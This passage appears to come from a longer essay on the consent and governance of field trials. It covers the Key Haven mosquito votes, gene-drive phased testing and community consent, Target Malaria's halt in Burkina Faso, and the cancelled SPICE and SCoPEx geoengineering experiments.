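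The question went on the ballot in November, in one version for Key Haven and another for the county. Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test* gave the counts:

| | Key Haven | Monroe County |
|---|---|---|
| For the trial | 224 (35%) | 23,218 (58%) |
| Against | 419 (65%) | 16,912 (42%) |
| Total votes | 643 | 40,130 |
| Margin | 195 against | 6,306 for |

Neither vote was binding. Most members of the district's board had said they would respect the will of the voters, according to the Cayman Compass, but the two votes conflicted. Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward* reported that the board then approved a contract with Oxitec by 3 votes to 2. The board's chairman, Phil Goodman, expected it to look for another site in the county.

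Key Haven therefore had a community veto, meaning a group's practical power to stop a test, whether or not the law grants it. This veto applied only to tests in Key Haven.

### From the ballot to the boxes

The next release plan took more than four years and involved a different mosquito, OX5034. The FDA handed responsibility for Oxitec's mosquitoes to the EPA in 2017, and the company applied to test OX5034 in 2019. In April 2020 the EPA granted a permit for up to 6,240 acres of Monroe County and a smaller area in Texas. Florida's agriculture department and the mosquito board both approved the plan later that year.

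The permit included a stop rule, a condition fixed in advance that ends or suspends a test. Oxitec had to sample the mosquitoes every week. If it found a single adult female with the gene, it had to halt all releases and spray the area with pesticide, according to the EPA's *Emerging Mosquito Control Technologies*. It also had to keep releases at least 500 metres from sewage works, commercial livestock and certain orchards, because tetracycline from those places might keep female offspring alive. After the last release, Oxitec had to keep monitoring until it had found no engineered mosquitoes for at least ten weeks. The EPA reports that the company never found a female with the gene.

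In April 2021 the project placed boxes of mosquito eggs, food and water in the Lower Keys (Miami Herald, *Major phase of Florida Keys GMO mosquito release complete, company says*, 2021). The boxes stood on private land with the owners' permission, and males hatched and flew out. The project released mosquitoes in three seasons, from 2021 to 2023.

The results reported from the Keys are rather thin for a trial that required so much patience from the public. Oxitec announced promising results from the first season in a webinar but had not yet published the data, according to Smithsonian magazine's *First U.S. Open-Air Test of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes Deemed a Success*. The project's fact sheet says that the males spread out and mated as intended, and that releases can reduce the local population. It reports that the strain cut numbers by up to 96% in Brazil but gives no figure for the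 Keys.

The permit expired in 2024. On 27 May 2026, responding to online rumours, the EPA said it had authorised no current releases of engineered mosquitoes in the United States (EPA, 2026). Oxitec, which has announced that it will become Flyttr (Oxitec, 2026), has applied for the registration it needs to sell the product. The EPA has meanwhile been working out what evidence to ask for about such products. It proposed ways to check that the saliva of engineered females contains no new proteins in a white paper, which it sent to an expert panel (EPA, 2025).

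### Which electorate?

Key Haven's best claim is that the trial would have happened to its residents. The all-affected principle usually raises the problem of deciding who is affected, but that was hardly a problem here because seawater and a highway already marked much of the neighbourhood's boundary. This isolation made Key Haven a good experimental site and also made its residents easy to identify and ask. A county vote could not protect them, because the county's majority of 6,306 was almost ten times the number of people who voted in Key Haven. The neighbourhood could have voted unanimously against the trial and still lost.

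The county has a claim too, mainly because dengue spreads between neighbourhoods. An infected person who drives between Key West and Key Haven can start new cases in either place, so the whole county stood to gain from a method that worked. The mosquito district also serves the whole county, and the county's voters could remove its board if it got the trial wrong. They filled three of the board's five seats on the same day as the referendum, and one commissioner lost his seat after 20 years, according to WLRN (2016).

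The two results also conflict less than they seem to. ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* (2016) printed the Key Haven question, which asked whether voters favoured a trial "in Key Haven". The county's question was similarly worded, but most people who answered it expected the mosquitoes to be released somewhere else. Some of them might have voted differently if the board had proposed a release on their own street. The county's yes vote is therefore good evidence that people wanted the district to try the method, but weak evidence that they would have accepted a trial where they lived.

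It makes sense to let the county decide whether to run a trial and let each neighbourhood decide whether to be the site. This is roughly what happened in 2016, though it was more accidental than planned. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a 2024 article, argues that the process was a model of fair democratic decision-making because Key Haven did not have to accept a risk it had rejected and Oxitec could go where opposition was weaker.

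This argument has two gaps. First, the county voted in 2016 on OX513A, whose offspring nearly all die, but the project released OX5034, whose male offspring survive and breed. The board's 2020 decision did cover the new strain. Second, weak opposition isn't the same as agreement. A neighbourhood may be quiet because its residents like the idea, haven't heard of it, or have no one to organise them. The fact sheet says that the district and the company chose exact locations "with the support of local communities", which is much harder to check than a vote of 419 to 224.

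### The neighbour of a volunteer

A homeowner who hosts a box lets the project use her garden, and she can presumably change her mind and ask for the box to be removed. But the mosquitoes also fly into the garden of her neighbour, who has agreed to nothing.

*New self-sexing Aedes aegypti strain eliminates barriers* reports a field study in which researchers dusted OX5034 males with coloured powder, released them and recaptured them in traps. The males travelled 54.8 metres on average and 198 metres at most. A circle with that maximum radius covers about 30 acres, or some 120 quarter-acre plots if one ignores roads and water, so one volunteer's permission can expose more than a hundred households to the mosquitoes.

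Still, the burden on each neighbour is small. The males do not bite, and in the same study they lived for 1.3 days on average. If the method works, the neighbour also gets fewer bites. It therefore seems reasonable for an elected board to decide on her behalf, provided that it tells her about the releases, gives her someone to complain to and publishes the results. But the authority for the releases then comes from the board and the regulators. Volunteers only give permission to place a box on their own property, and a project cannot cite them as proof of local consent because they include only the people who agreed.

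Asking everyone is at least possible. In Cairns, Australia, a different programme planned to release mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to transmit dengue. It spent two years talking to residents of two suburbs and then decided to seek written consent from each household, according to *Factors influencing community engagement approaches used in Aedes aegypti management in Cairns*. From such a survey, the programme can learn how many people object, and where they live, before the first release, but a household that objects still cannot keep the insects out.

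### Objections to a neighbourhood veto

Goodman thought that Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety. CIDRAP's *Florida split over genetically modified mosquitoes* mentions early reports that wrongly linked the insects to the birth defects seen during Brazil's Zika epidemic. Some evidence also suggests that people react to the method more than to the risk. The American company MosquitoMate makes its males effectively sterile with the bacterium *Wolbachia*, without altering any genes. *Driving towards ecotechnologies* calls the two companies' sterile males functionally equivalent but describes a striking difference in public perception, possibly because the bacterium seems more natural.

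The choice of Key Haven as the release site explains the split better than misinformation does. Rumours about Brazil could reach voters all over the county, as could the signs and mailers of the campaign in favour of the trial, but the mosquitoes were coming to Key Haven. A resident could accept every safety finding and still not want to live at the first American test site for a product whose benefits were unproven. Any doubt that false claims cast on the neighbourhood's vote against the trial would also apply to the county's vote for it. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports critics' concern that both Oxitec and environmental groups had swayed the public, so that neither vote clearly showed what people wanted.

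Official consultations are a poor substitute for a vote because regulators mostly want technical information. The EPA considered more than 30,000 public comments on the OX5034 application, according to the fact sheet, and replied to the substantive ones. *Public engagement pathways for emerging GM insect technologies* describes how the European food safety authority and similar bodies collect comments on their risk assessments but treat the values behind them as out of scope. Residents who would rather not go first can vote against a trial for that reason, but the same objection is useless in a technical consultation.

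The more serious objection is that a veto can harm other people's health. Amesh Adalja, an American doctor, argues that the tools to control these mosquitoes already exist and that the reasons for not fully controlling them are not scientific. *The Mosquito Man Was Right* (Adalja, 2026) reports that three Florida counties declared emergencies over locally caught dengue in September 2026, after a woman died of it. If every neighbourhood used its veto, no one would find out whether engineered mosquitoes prevent such deaths.

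After Key Haven refused, the board still had plenty of other places in the Keys to look, even if some of them would also have refused to host the trial. Goodman told Gov1 that only two precincts in the county had voted against it, and WLRN counted 33 precincts in all. A veto sacrifices little when the trial can move to another site, but much more when only one site is suitable or every possible site refuses. The benefit lost through Key Haven's refusal was also uncertain, because the trials measured mosquitoes and not cases of dengue.

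The 2016 vote also doesn't explain why Florida has no engineered mosquitoes in 2026. The change of regulator and the switch to a new strain took up much of the time before 2021, and the project then ran for three seasons without Key Haven. Oxitec now lacks a federal registration, which neighbourhoods don't vote on.

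## Gene drives, phased testing and community authorisation, 2014 to 2026

Oxitec's engineered genes die out unless the company keeps releasing mosquitoes. A gene drive is a piece of engineered DNA that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population after one small release. Researchers hope to use drives against crop pests, invasive mice on islands and, above all, the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, and Africa bore 95% of the burden, according to *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, a 2026 Think Global Health commentary in favour of field trials.

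According to the same commentary, nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito in Africa. The argument over permission is therefore ahead of the technology, which is unusual. In Cambridge, Tulelake and the Keys, people began arguing when a laboratory or a release was already planned.

### How a drive spreads

A mosquito has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and passes one of the two at random to each offspring. If it carries a single copy of an engineered gene, about half its offspring inherit that gene.

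In 2003 the biologist Austin Burt suggested altering wild populations with "selfish" genes, which copy themselves into a chosen stretch of DNA. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which combines an enzyme that cuts DNA with a guide molecule that determines where, later made this practical. Collins (2018) explains in *Gene drives in our future* that when an animal inherits a gene drive from only one parent, the enzyme cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent. The cell then repairs the break by copying the chromosome that carries the drive. The animal now has the drive on both chromosomes and passes it to almost all its offspring, more than 90% according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026).

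Suppose that 1% of the copies of some gene in a population are the engineered version, that the mosquitoes mate at random and that the change does them no harm. An ordinary engineered gene stays at about 1%. If a mosquito with one copy of a drive passes it to 95% of its offspring, the drive takes over within ten generations:

| Generation | Ordinary gene | Gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
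| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 12% |
| 6 | 1% | 37% |
| 8 | 1% | 80% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

Releasing one hundredth as many mosquitoes would delay a gene drive's spread by only about seven generations, because the drive's share almost doubles each generation while it is rare. Real drives can spread more slowly, because many harm their carriers and mutations can make the target DNA resistant to cutting.

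Some gene drives would replace a population with mosquitoes that cannot transmit malaria. Others would suppress the population, for example by making females infertile. In a small laboratory study, a suppression drive wiped out captive populations in 8 to 12 generations, according to the Science News article *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?*.

A small field trial of gene-drive mosquitoes may amount to a full release, because the number released is a poor guide to how many people will eventually live among their descendants. In a drug trial, only the people who take the drug are exposed to it, so a cautious researcher can start with twenty. Issues in Science and Technology's *Gene Drives* asks how regulators should evaluate a trial that might become the equivalent of a full-scale release. Regulators cannot simply wait for better data, because some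 data on ecological effects can only come from a release.

### The five phases

The usual approach is to test in stages. The World Health Organization (WHO) set out a phased pathway for engineered mosquitoes in 2014. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government on science, adapted and expanded it for gene drives in *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016).

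| Phase | What researchers do | Who reviews or approves it | What they need before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Preparation | Write the research plan, set thresholds for success and choose criteria for sites | Biosafety committee, expert advisers, regulators and funders | A plan for containment and for limiting harm |
| 1. Laboratory | Test in small cages whether the drive works, stays stable over generations and cuts DNA in the wrong places | Biosafety committee | Evidence that it works and is safe in the laboratory, and tools to limit an accidental release |
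| 2. Field research | Repeat the tests in large outdoor cages or at isolated sites, and look for effects on other species | Regulators and local communities | Similar behaviour under natural conditions, measured against endpoints agreed beforehand |
| 3. Staged release | Make a series of open releases and measure spread, ecological effects and, in some trials, disease | Regulators, communities and others with a stake | Evidence that the drive meets its thresholds, and the capacity to monitor it |
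| 4. Surveillance | Check whether the effect lasts and whether anything unexpected happens | Authorities that manage the programme, with surveys of public support | None, as monitoring continues |

The thresholds come from a "target product profile", a list of minimum standards borrowed from drug development. In the National Academies' hypothetical example, more than 95% of the target species must take up the drive, and the population must fall by more than 60%, with the effect appearing within a year. Interbreeding with related species nearby must stay below 1% over ten generations. Checking this last standard in the wild would take ten generations, which is also how long the drive in the table above needs to reach 99%, so the drive would be almost everywhere by the time anyone could confirm that it had met the standard.

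The pathway also lets researchers go back to repeat or refine earlier studies when they learn something new. If a drive stops working after several generations in a cage, they redesign it. If mosquitoes escape during phase 2, researchers can use traps or insecticide, provided they have checked beforehand that the strain is not resistant to the insecticide. If surveillance in phase 4 finds that the guide molecule has mutated and now recognises other DNA, the people running the programme may have to manage it differently.

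Returning to an earlier phase works well up to phase 2, and most of this approach would also suit a test of an AI agent. If a drive is built to spread, however, the released mosquitoes remain in the wild even after researchers return from phase 3 to the laboratory. The National Academies therefore advise having monitoring in place before the first release, because a drive can spread fast.

According to Collins, the committee supported laboratory work and controlled field trials but found too little evidence to justify releasing gene-drive organisms into the environment. This position is consistent only if containment can keep a controlled trial from becoming a release.

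### Keeping a drive in one place

Geography is the simplest way to contain the organisms. An uninhabited island limits where they can go and avoids most of the problem of consent. Such an island suits a trial on invasive mice better than one on malaria mosquitoes, which feed on people.

Where geography does not prevent a drive from spreading, researchers can rely on ecology, by working in a climate that would kill an escaped insect or using a strain that needs a nutrient missing from its surroundings. The National Academies call such methods "confinement" and reserve "containment" for physical barriers. The drive can also target a DNA sequence that only the isolated population has, so that it would have nothing to cut if a carrier reached the mainland.

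The remaining options involve the design of the drive itself. A high-threshold drive spreads only once more than half the population carries it, so a few stray carriers should not establish it elsewhere. A self-limiting drive spreads for a few generations and then disappears. In a split drive, the cutting enzyme and its guide sit in separate places, and the copying works only when both are present. One laboratory has been developing small molecules that switch a drive on or off, which might let researchers confine a trial to the area where they supply the chemical.

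Developers also propose to undo a gene drive with a second one. The National Academies noted that researchers had shown this only in the laboratory, and that the second drive would restore the original sequence but leave the cutting enzyme and a guide in the animals' DNA. A community therefore could not use this method to get its unmodified mosquitoes back.

The gene drive designs that are easiest to test safely are the least suited to malaria, because a drive that stays in one valley would have to be released in thousands of them. An article in Issues in Science and Technology, published about three years after the National Academies' report, found that drives built to spread widely were further along than local ones.

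Americans disagree about whether containment makes a drive more acceptable. Researchers at North Carolina State University surveyed adults across the country about using drives on farm pests. For a non-native pest, 61% supported a suppression drive whose spread could be limited and 14% opposed it. Without limits, support fell to 33% and opposition rose to 34%. But in 18 online focus groups in California about mosquito-borne disease, around 75% of participants found wide-spreading drives acceptable and only 54% accepted self-limiting ones, apparently because they thought the wide-spreading kind was more cost-effective. People may want different things from a drive against disease and a drive against farm pests, and neither group had to live with malaria.

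### The core commitments of 2020

In December 2020, 44 developers, ecologists, ethicists and policy experts published a pledge on how they would run field trials. They included Luke Alphey, Oxitec's founder, and George Church, who had worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard in the 1970s. *Core commitments for field trials of gene drive organisms* (Long, Alphey and colleagues, 2020) grouped the promises under four headings: fair partnership and transparency, efficacy and safety, regulatory evaluation, and monitoring and mitigation.

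Several of the promises are specific enough to be useful. Developers will agree with local partners on what counts as safe, and will make their data public whether or not the results are favourable. Before a trial starts, they will set a kind of stop rule by defining the conditions that trigger countermeasures. They will also have pesticide in stock and people ready to spray it. If they plan to use a second genetic system to remove the drive, they will test it in the laboratory before the trial. Community members will take part in interim reviews, including any decision to redesign or end the trial.

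The signatories acknowledged that no regulator could enforce the pledge. They also limited it to drives that cannot spread indefinitely and to wide-spreading drives at ecologically isolated sites. This was prudent, since nobody could honestly promise to contain a wide-spreading drive released anywhere else, but it means the pledge does not cover the eventual use of the most advanced malaria drives on the African mainland.

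The signatories wrote that most of them worked in high-income countries because most developers were there. None of the 44 listed an African institution. They promised fair partnership with the countries where the trials would probably take place. This was better than saying nothing, but it somewhat resembled the Asilomar scientists' promise to consult the public afterwards.

### Is anyone a research subject?

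In 2017 the bioethicists Carolyn Neuhaus and Arthur Caplan argued that field trials of engineered insects need the agreement of a community but not the consent of each resident. They reasoned that testers study the insects, so a trial has, strictly speaking, no human subjects, and the rules requiring every subject's informed consent do not apply. Nor could anyone collect consent from every person in a release area. But the insects will still fly into people's gardens and their children's playgrounds, and in a democracy people should have some control over that. They concluded that testers should seek community authorisation, preferably after residents have debated the matter with one another.

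The conclusion is more convincing than the first premise. A gap in the rules does not prove that a resident has no claim to be asked, and the same is true of the florist who gets a message from a purchasing agent. The second premise also needs qualifying, because the *Wolbachia* programme in Cairns did decide to ask every household, although honouring every refusal is rarely feasible.

Some trials will also have human subjects. George, Kuiken and Delborne (2019), in *Articulating ‘free, prior and informed consent’ (FPIC) for engineered gene drives*, cite earlier work saying that individual consent is still necessary when researchers collect clinical data, interview people or record personal details such as an address. A trial that measures whether a drive reduces malaria will involve at least one of these activities. A villager in such a trial could refuse to give a blood sample but would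 have no way to refuse the drive.

*Community engagement and field trials of genetically modified insects and animals* holds that the consent of people living nearby is neither necessary nor sufficient. It proposes community advisory boards and deliberative forums, and accepts that the outcome will override some people's preferences. Even if every resident signed a form, a release would change an environment that others share, so the decision should still be collective. But treating consent as unnecessary leaves dissenters with little recourse. Jerome Singh (2019), in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, examines what researchers owe to people who may not consent, a question that a vote in favour of release does not settle.

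### Free, prior and informed consent

A second tradition starts from the rights of Indigenous peoples. Free, prior and informed consent is a principle in international law that first applied when a government or company wanted to move an Indigenous community off its land. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples extended it to matters such as military activity and the storage of hazardous waste. A UN workshop in 2005 defined the terms. "Free" means without coercion or manipulation. "Prior" means before the activity begins. "Informed" means that people can understand the activity's purpose, size, duration and reversibility, among other things. "Consent" means that the community approves after a consultation in which it takes part as an equal.

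UN bodies began to apply the principle to gene drives in 2017. An expert group under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty with 196 parties, said that such consent "might be warranted". In 2018 the parties called for it "as appropriate". George and colleagues point out that the convention has not specified how to obtain this consent, and that countries would have to write it into national law to make it enforceable.

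They make three specific demands. First, researchers should tell the community more, including what is uncertain and what the alternatives are, among them doing nothing. Second, researchers should ask for consent repeatedly as the work develops. Third, researchers should share power from the start, so that residents help choose the problem and the method rather than only voting on a finished product.

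The Mice Against Ticks project, on islands off Massachusetts, comes closest to this. Its researchers want to use engineered mice to interrupt the spread of Lyme disease, and they asked residents for their views before developing the mice. Residents joined steering committees, and their involvement reportedly revealed ecological consequences that the team had not expected. The project then decided against even a local gene drive and chose another method. George and colleagues concede that the islanders are close to the scientists in education and income, so the same process might be harder elsewhere.

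In practice, the two approaches differ in timing. Community authorisation mostly concerns a trial that has already been designed, while free, prior and informed consent, in this demanding version, begins when the design is still open and continues afterwards. This form of consent is slower and easier to fake. Critics of its use in mining and energy projects describe consultations that gave communities no real power and were then used to legitimise the result.

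### Who speaks for a community

Both approaches need someone to consent on everyone else's behalf. An advisory board can represent the community, but the developer can also fill it with people likely to agree. Approaching village leaders first is respectful, but George and colleagues warn against making them permanent gatekeepers, because people of lower status may have knowledge or widely shared views that are never raised at the meeting. They recommend consulting these people too, while taking care not to offend local custom. This is sound advice for collecting opinions, but it does not cover what a researcher should do if the chief agrees and most of the women in the village object.

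Under the WHO's 2014 guidance, researchers should take steps to identify the affected communities, tell them they may have interests at stake, find out and respond to their concerns, and reach "some form of agreement" on whether the trial should go ahead. That phrase is probably vague on purpose, since villages make decisions in many ways. But it allows a project to report an agreement without saying who took part or how many people objected.

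Collins reports that the National Academies' committee distinguished three groups: communities, who live in or near a possible release site; stakeholders, who have a direct personal or professional interest; and wider publics, who take part in democratic decisions but have no direct connection to the release. These categories work for a drive that stays in one place. If a drive spreads, people who belonged to the wider public in the first year are living with it a few years later. Requiring consent from every community it might reach would bring back the problem of unanimity, this time among villages rather than residents.

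### Taking permission back

A patient can leave a drug trial at any time, but whether a community can leave a field trial depends largely on the organism released. A village that withdraws consent to the release of sterile males can refuse the next batch, and those already released will die within weeks. With a self-limiting drive, the village would have to wait some generations for the drive to die out. Withdrawing consent would not stop a drive built to spread, unless a reversal drive worked as well outdoors as it does in the laboratory.

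George and colleagues mention withdrawal mainly to reassure developers, arguing that sudden withdrawals are less likely if residents have helped to design the project. That is plausible, but the right to withdraw matters most to people who did not expect to use it. A better rule would require broader permission for releases that are harder to reverse. A village council might reasonably approve a release that dies out by itself, but a release that cannot be undone also binds people who are not yet born, so it should need wider agreement and a tested way to stop it. On this view, containment helps make permission worthwhile because it lets people say no later.

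### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. The research consortium is led from Imperial College London, with Burt as principal investigator and core funding from the Gates Foundation. It aims to suppress malaria mosquitoes in sub-Saharan Africa with a gene drive designed to spread widely. In Burkina Faso, it worked with a national research institute and planned to work up to the drive in stages, starting with strains that could not spread.

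In July 2019 the project released several thousand sterile engineered males, which carried no gene drive, near the village of Bana. The team had spent years explaining the work to villagers and seeking their approval, and George and colleagues count the project as an early, imperfect attempt at free, prior and informed consent. In an open letter that year, African civil-society groups demanded an end to the releases and wrote that "we have the right to say no". Other critics said the villagers had not received enough information to decide for themselves.

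The five phases do not address how consent to an early release relates to later ones. A village that agrees to a release of harmless sterile male mosquitoes is also helping to prepare for a gene drive that may one day spread across the continent. The first release offers the village almost no benefit, and its consent is not informed unless it knows what the programme plans to do later. Consent to the first strain also does not cover the next, a problem that arose in Florida too when Oxitec changed mosquitoes after the vote.

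The second strain, a "male-bias" mosquito, produces mostly sons and also had no gene drive. In July 2025 the national biosafety and environmental agencies and a health research ethics committee approved its release. Target Malaria reported that the communities at the field sites had also agreed. On 11 August the team made one small release, in the village of Souroukoudingan.

A week later the authorities sealed the project's facilities. The research ministry announced that it had halted all of Target Malaria's activities in the country and would destroy the remaining samples, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*. A national coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. A press release from the African Centre for Biodiversity (2025), which campaigns against genetically modified organisms, alleged that the project had used intimidation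 and false promises to get consent and had divided communities.

These allegations are serious, but they come from committed opponents, and the assurance that the villages agreed comes from the project itself. An independent account of the village meetings, including how many people objected, would be better evidence than either. A developer should arrange for such an account before a release, because people are unlikely to trust one that the developer writes after a dispute.

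The halt does not show that the villagers had changed their minds. Villages in Burkina Faso had apparently approved the work that the national government stopped, whereas in the Keys a neighbourhood refused a trial that the county had approved. The government had strong legal grounds to think that a few villages could not authorise a national programme. But it had come to power in a coup in 2022, so its own legitimacy was weaker than that of an elected board, and people in Souroukoudingan who wanted the trial could not object by voting.

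Still, the staging worked as intended in one respect, because it let a government stop the project. The mosquitoes had no gene drive, so closing a laboratory and waiting was enough. An order to stop might have come too late if it had been given a week after the release of a wide-spreading drive.

Target Malaria (2025) responded that its priority was now to listen and keep talking with Burkina Faso. According to Think Global Health, the project continues to work with regulators and communities in Uganda, using strains without a gene drive, but has no releases planned there. Scientists at Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute, working with Imperial College, have made mosquitoes that have malaria-blocking traits and can carry a gene drive, and have tested them under containment. Equatorial Guinea has begun a partnership with the University of California to consider gene drives for its malaria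 strategy.

The harm done by the halt is hard to estimate. Malaria kills almost 1,700 people a day, and, as Think Global Health complains, critics of gene drives describe the risks of release more vividly than the risks of waiting. But the strain that Burkina Faso stopped was a research tool, and no gene drive was ready to take its place. The halt will have led to more deaths only if a gene drive eventually works and arrives later because of the halt.

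The commentary's best proposal is that developers should supply the mosquitoes and the safety data, but should not also be the trials' main sponsors, publicists and judges of readiness. Independent African-led groups would carry out the evaluation, national authorities would approve it, and everyone would know from the start how it could be stopped. Target Malaria developed its mosquitoes, explained them to villagers and reported the villagers' agreement. Even if it did all three scrupulously, an opponent could always object that the developer had gathered consent for its own product.

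### Countries that nobody asked

A gene drive approved in one country could spread to a neighbouring country whose regulators had refused it. Collins notes that existing regulation generally assumes a modified organism will stay where it is released. A drive, however, can spread wherever its species breeds.

In 2016 and again in 2018, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity considered a moratorium on gene drive releases until governments agreed on rules, but both times they chose cautious conditions for field trials instead. Issues in Science and Technology welcomed this because "gene drive" covers many designs and regulators should judge each by what it does. That argument is good for local and self-limiting drives but weaker for drives that spread widely, because one country's approval may decide the matter for its neighbours.

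The International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, has debated the same question. George and colleagues cite a 2019 draft of its principles that required such consent before anyone introduces a gene drive, which was firmer than anything in the convention. In Abu Dhabi in October 2025, its members adopted a policy on synthetic biology, the field that includes gene drives, and narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. Neither vote binds governments. A gene drive that took hold in one village in Burkina Faso could reach people in all six neighbouring countries.

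## Cancelled atmospheric experiments, 2011 to 2026

Three climate experiments met opposition between 2011 and 2024, and all three ended early. One team wanted to pump water up a hose, another to fly a balloon, and a third to spray sea salt from a ship. Unlike gene drives, which alarm neighbouring countries because they can spread, these experiments would have spread very little. Many objectors worried less about the tests than about what they might lead to.

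Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. The best-known method would scatter fine particles in the stratosphere, imitating the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which briefly lowered global temperatures. Another would spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to brighten them. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, explains that scientists understand the likely effect on global temperature fairly well but are much less sure about the effects on monsoons, farming and ecosystems. The particles do not stay up for long, so someone would have to keep spraying, and a sudden stop could make temperatures jump. Critics also fear that the hope of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions, a problem known as "moral hazard". Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, a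 history of attempts to govern the field, write that this fear was a main reason scientists long treated the research as taboo.

### Two baths of water

After a workshop in 2010, a British research council gave £1.6 million to a project called Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE). Its members, from several universities and an aerospace company, studied which particles would reflect sunlight best, how to lift them and what they would do to the climate. One idea was to pump the particles up a pipe about twelve miles long, with a balloon holding up the top and a ship anchoring the bottom.

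The outdoor test was planned at one-twentieth of that scale. A balloon over a deserted field in Norfolk would hold up a one-kilometre hose, and the team would pump 150 litres of water through it to learn how the balloon and its tether moved. In *Testbed news* (2012), a post on his blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, the project's leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, compared that amount to two baths of water and wrote that it was hard to imagine a more benign experiment. When the team announced the test in September 2011, more than 50 organisations signed a petition against it.

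The funders would release money for the test only after the project passed a checkpoint called a "stage gate". A panel of academics and one representative of a non-governmental organisation advised them on whether the team had met five criteria. Two covered safety, risk management and compliance with regulations. The others required the team to communicate clearly with the public, consider the technology's future uses and their effects, and engage with interested groups. The test hose would carry water, which left little to review, but the criterion on future uses required the team to address the twelve-mile pipe as well.

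The test never passed the gate. In Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the project, blamed the funder for taking so long to approve it and said the team had "had enough of waiting". Watson wrote in May 2012 that all the partners had agreed to call off the test. His own reasons were that there were no international rules for such experiments, that a patent had created a possible conflict of interest, and that discussing these issues properly would delay the results until they were too late to help the project's modellers.

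Cressey's *Canceled*, published in Nature, reported that the patent application described an "apparatus for transporting and dispersing solid particles into the Earth's stratosphere". Hunt and Peter Davidson, a consultant, had filed it before the project began. Davidson then served as a mentor at the workshop where SPICE took shape. He said he had stayed out of the discussions of SPICE and had told the main funder that he might have a patent. Many members of the team learned the details only a year into the project. Nobody accused either man of wrongdoing, and Hunt said any income would go to climate charities.

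Still, the application damaged the project. A patent on a device for dispersing particles in the stratosphere makes money only if someone eventually disperses them there. Watson's team had agreed to publish everything and not to profit from the work, but critics could now argue that somebody stood to gain if the research led to deployment.

### A balloon over Kiruna

Researchers at Harvard University first proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, in 2014. They wanted to release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, mostly calcium carbonate, from a balloon and observe how the particles mixed and spread, according to SRM360's *SCoPEx*. Talati notes that a typical plane flight emits more. The Watchers' *Sweden cancels controversial balloon test to artificially cool the Earth* (2021) reported that the balloon would release 600 kilograms of material.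 That was the planned weight of the whole payload, so the article overstated the release by a factor of at least 300.

The team openly described the project as a solar geoengineering experiment, and in 2019 Harvard appointed an outside committee to advise on safety, law, finances, scientific merit and public engagement. The balloon's steerable gondola had never flown, so the researchers planned an equipment flight for June 2021 from the Swedish Space Corporation's base at Kiruna, in the Arctic. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory in charge, said the flight would test the winch, propellers, power and communications, and would carry no particles or device for releasing them. It noted that more than 300 balloons had flown in the stratosphere in 2019. It chose Sweden partly because no American operator could offer a suitable launch that summer, and said the balloon would probably land where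 very few people lived.

Kiruna is in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people, some of whom herd reindeer there. An empty landing site makes sense for flight safety. However, *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of the dispute, reports criticism from the writer Naomi Klein, who argued that geoengineers' preference for remote places repeated the colonial habit of treating inhabited land as if it belonged to nobody.

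The advisory committee planned to finish its financial, legal and technical reviews by 15 February 2021 and then decide whether to recommend the flight, according to its *SCoPEx Proposed Platform Launch Announcement*. That month the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, heard about the flight from an Indigenous campaign group opposed to geoengineering. The council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee to demand that the flight not take place.

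The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* objected that spraying the stratosphere risked catastrophe, that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large, and that almost all the committee's members lived in the United States. It concluded that such research should wait for full global consensus.

David Keith, one of the project's leaders, told the Harvard student newspaper that most climate scientists did not share the Council's view of the risks. He also said the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the Swedish government. *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun* (Kahn and Levien, 2021) reports that the team offered to meet the Council after it raised concerns, but the Council declined. Its vice-president, Åsa Larsson-Blind, explained that people would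 treat a dialogue as a negotiation, after which the test could go ahead with a few adjustments.

### Who cancelled the flight

Reports disagree about who stopped the flight. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) opens by saying that scientists called it off. Talati, who was between two terms on the committee at the time, also writes that the researchers cancelled it. SRM360 says the Swedish government did.

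The Swedish Space Corporation's *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021), dated 7 March, called a favourable recommendation from the committee a prerequisite for the flight, but added that "SSC will make the final decision". On 31 March the company announced that it had decided, "in agreement with Harvard", not to conduct the flight that summer. The committee separately recommended suspending any equipment flights in Sweden until it had consulted people there, and the researchers said they fully supported this.

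The company therefore cancelled the June flight, leaving SCoPEx without a host, and the committee put later Swedish flights on hold. The Swedish state owns the company, which probably explains why some accounts attribute the cancellation to the government, but Larsson-Blind distinguished between the company and the government.

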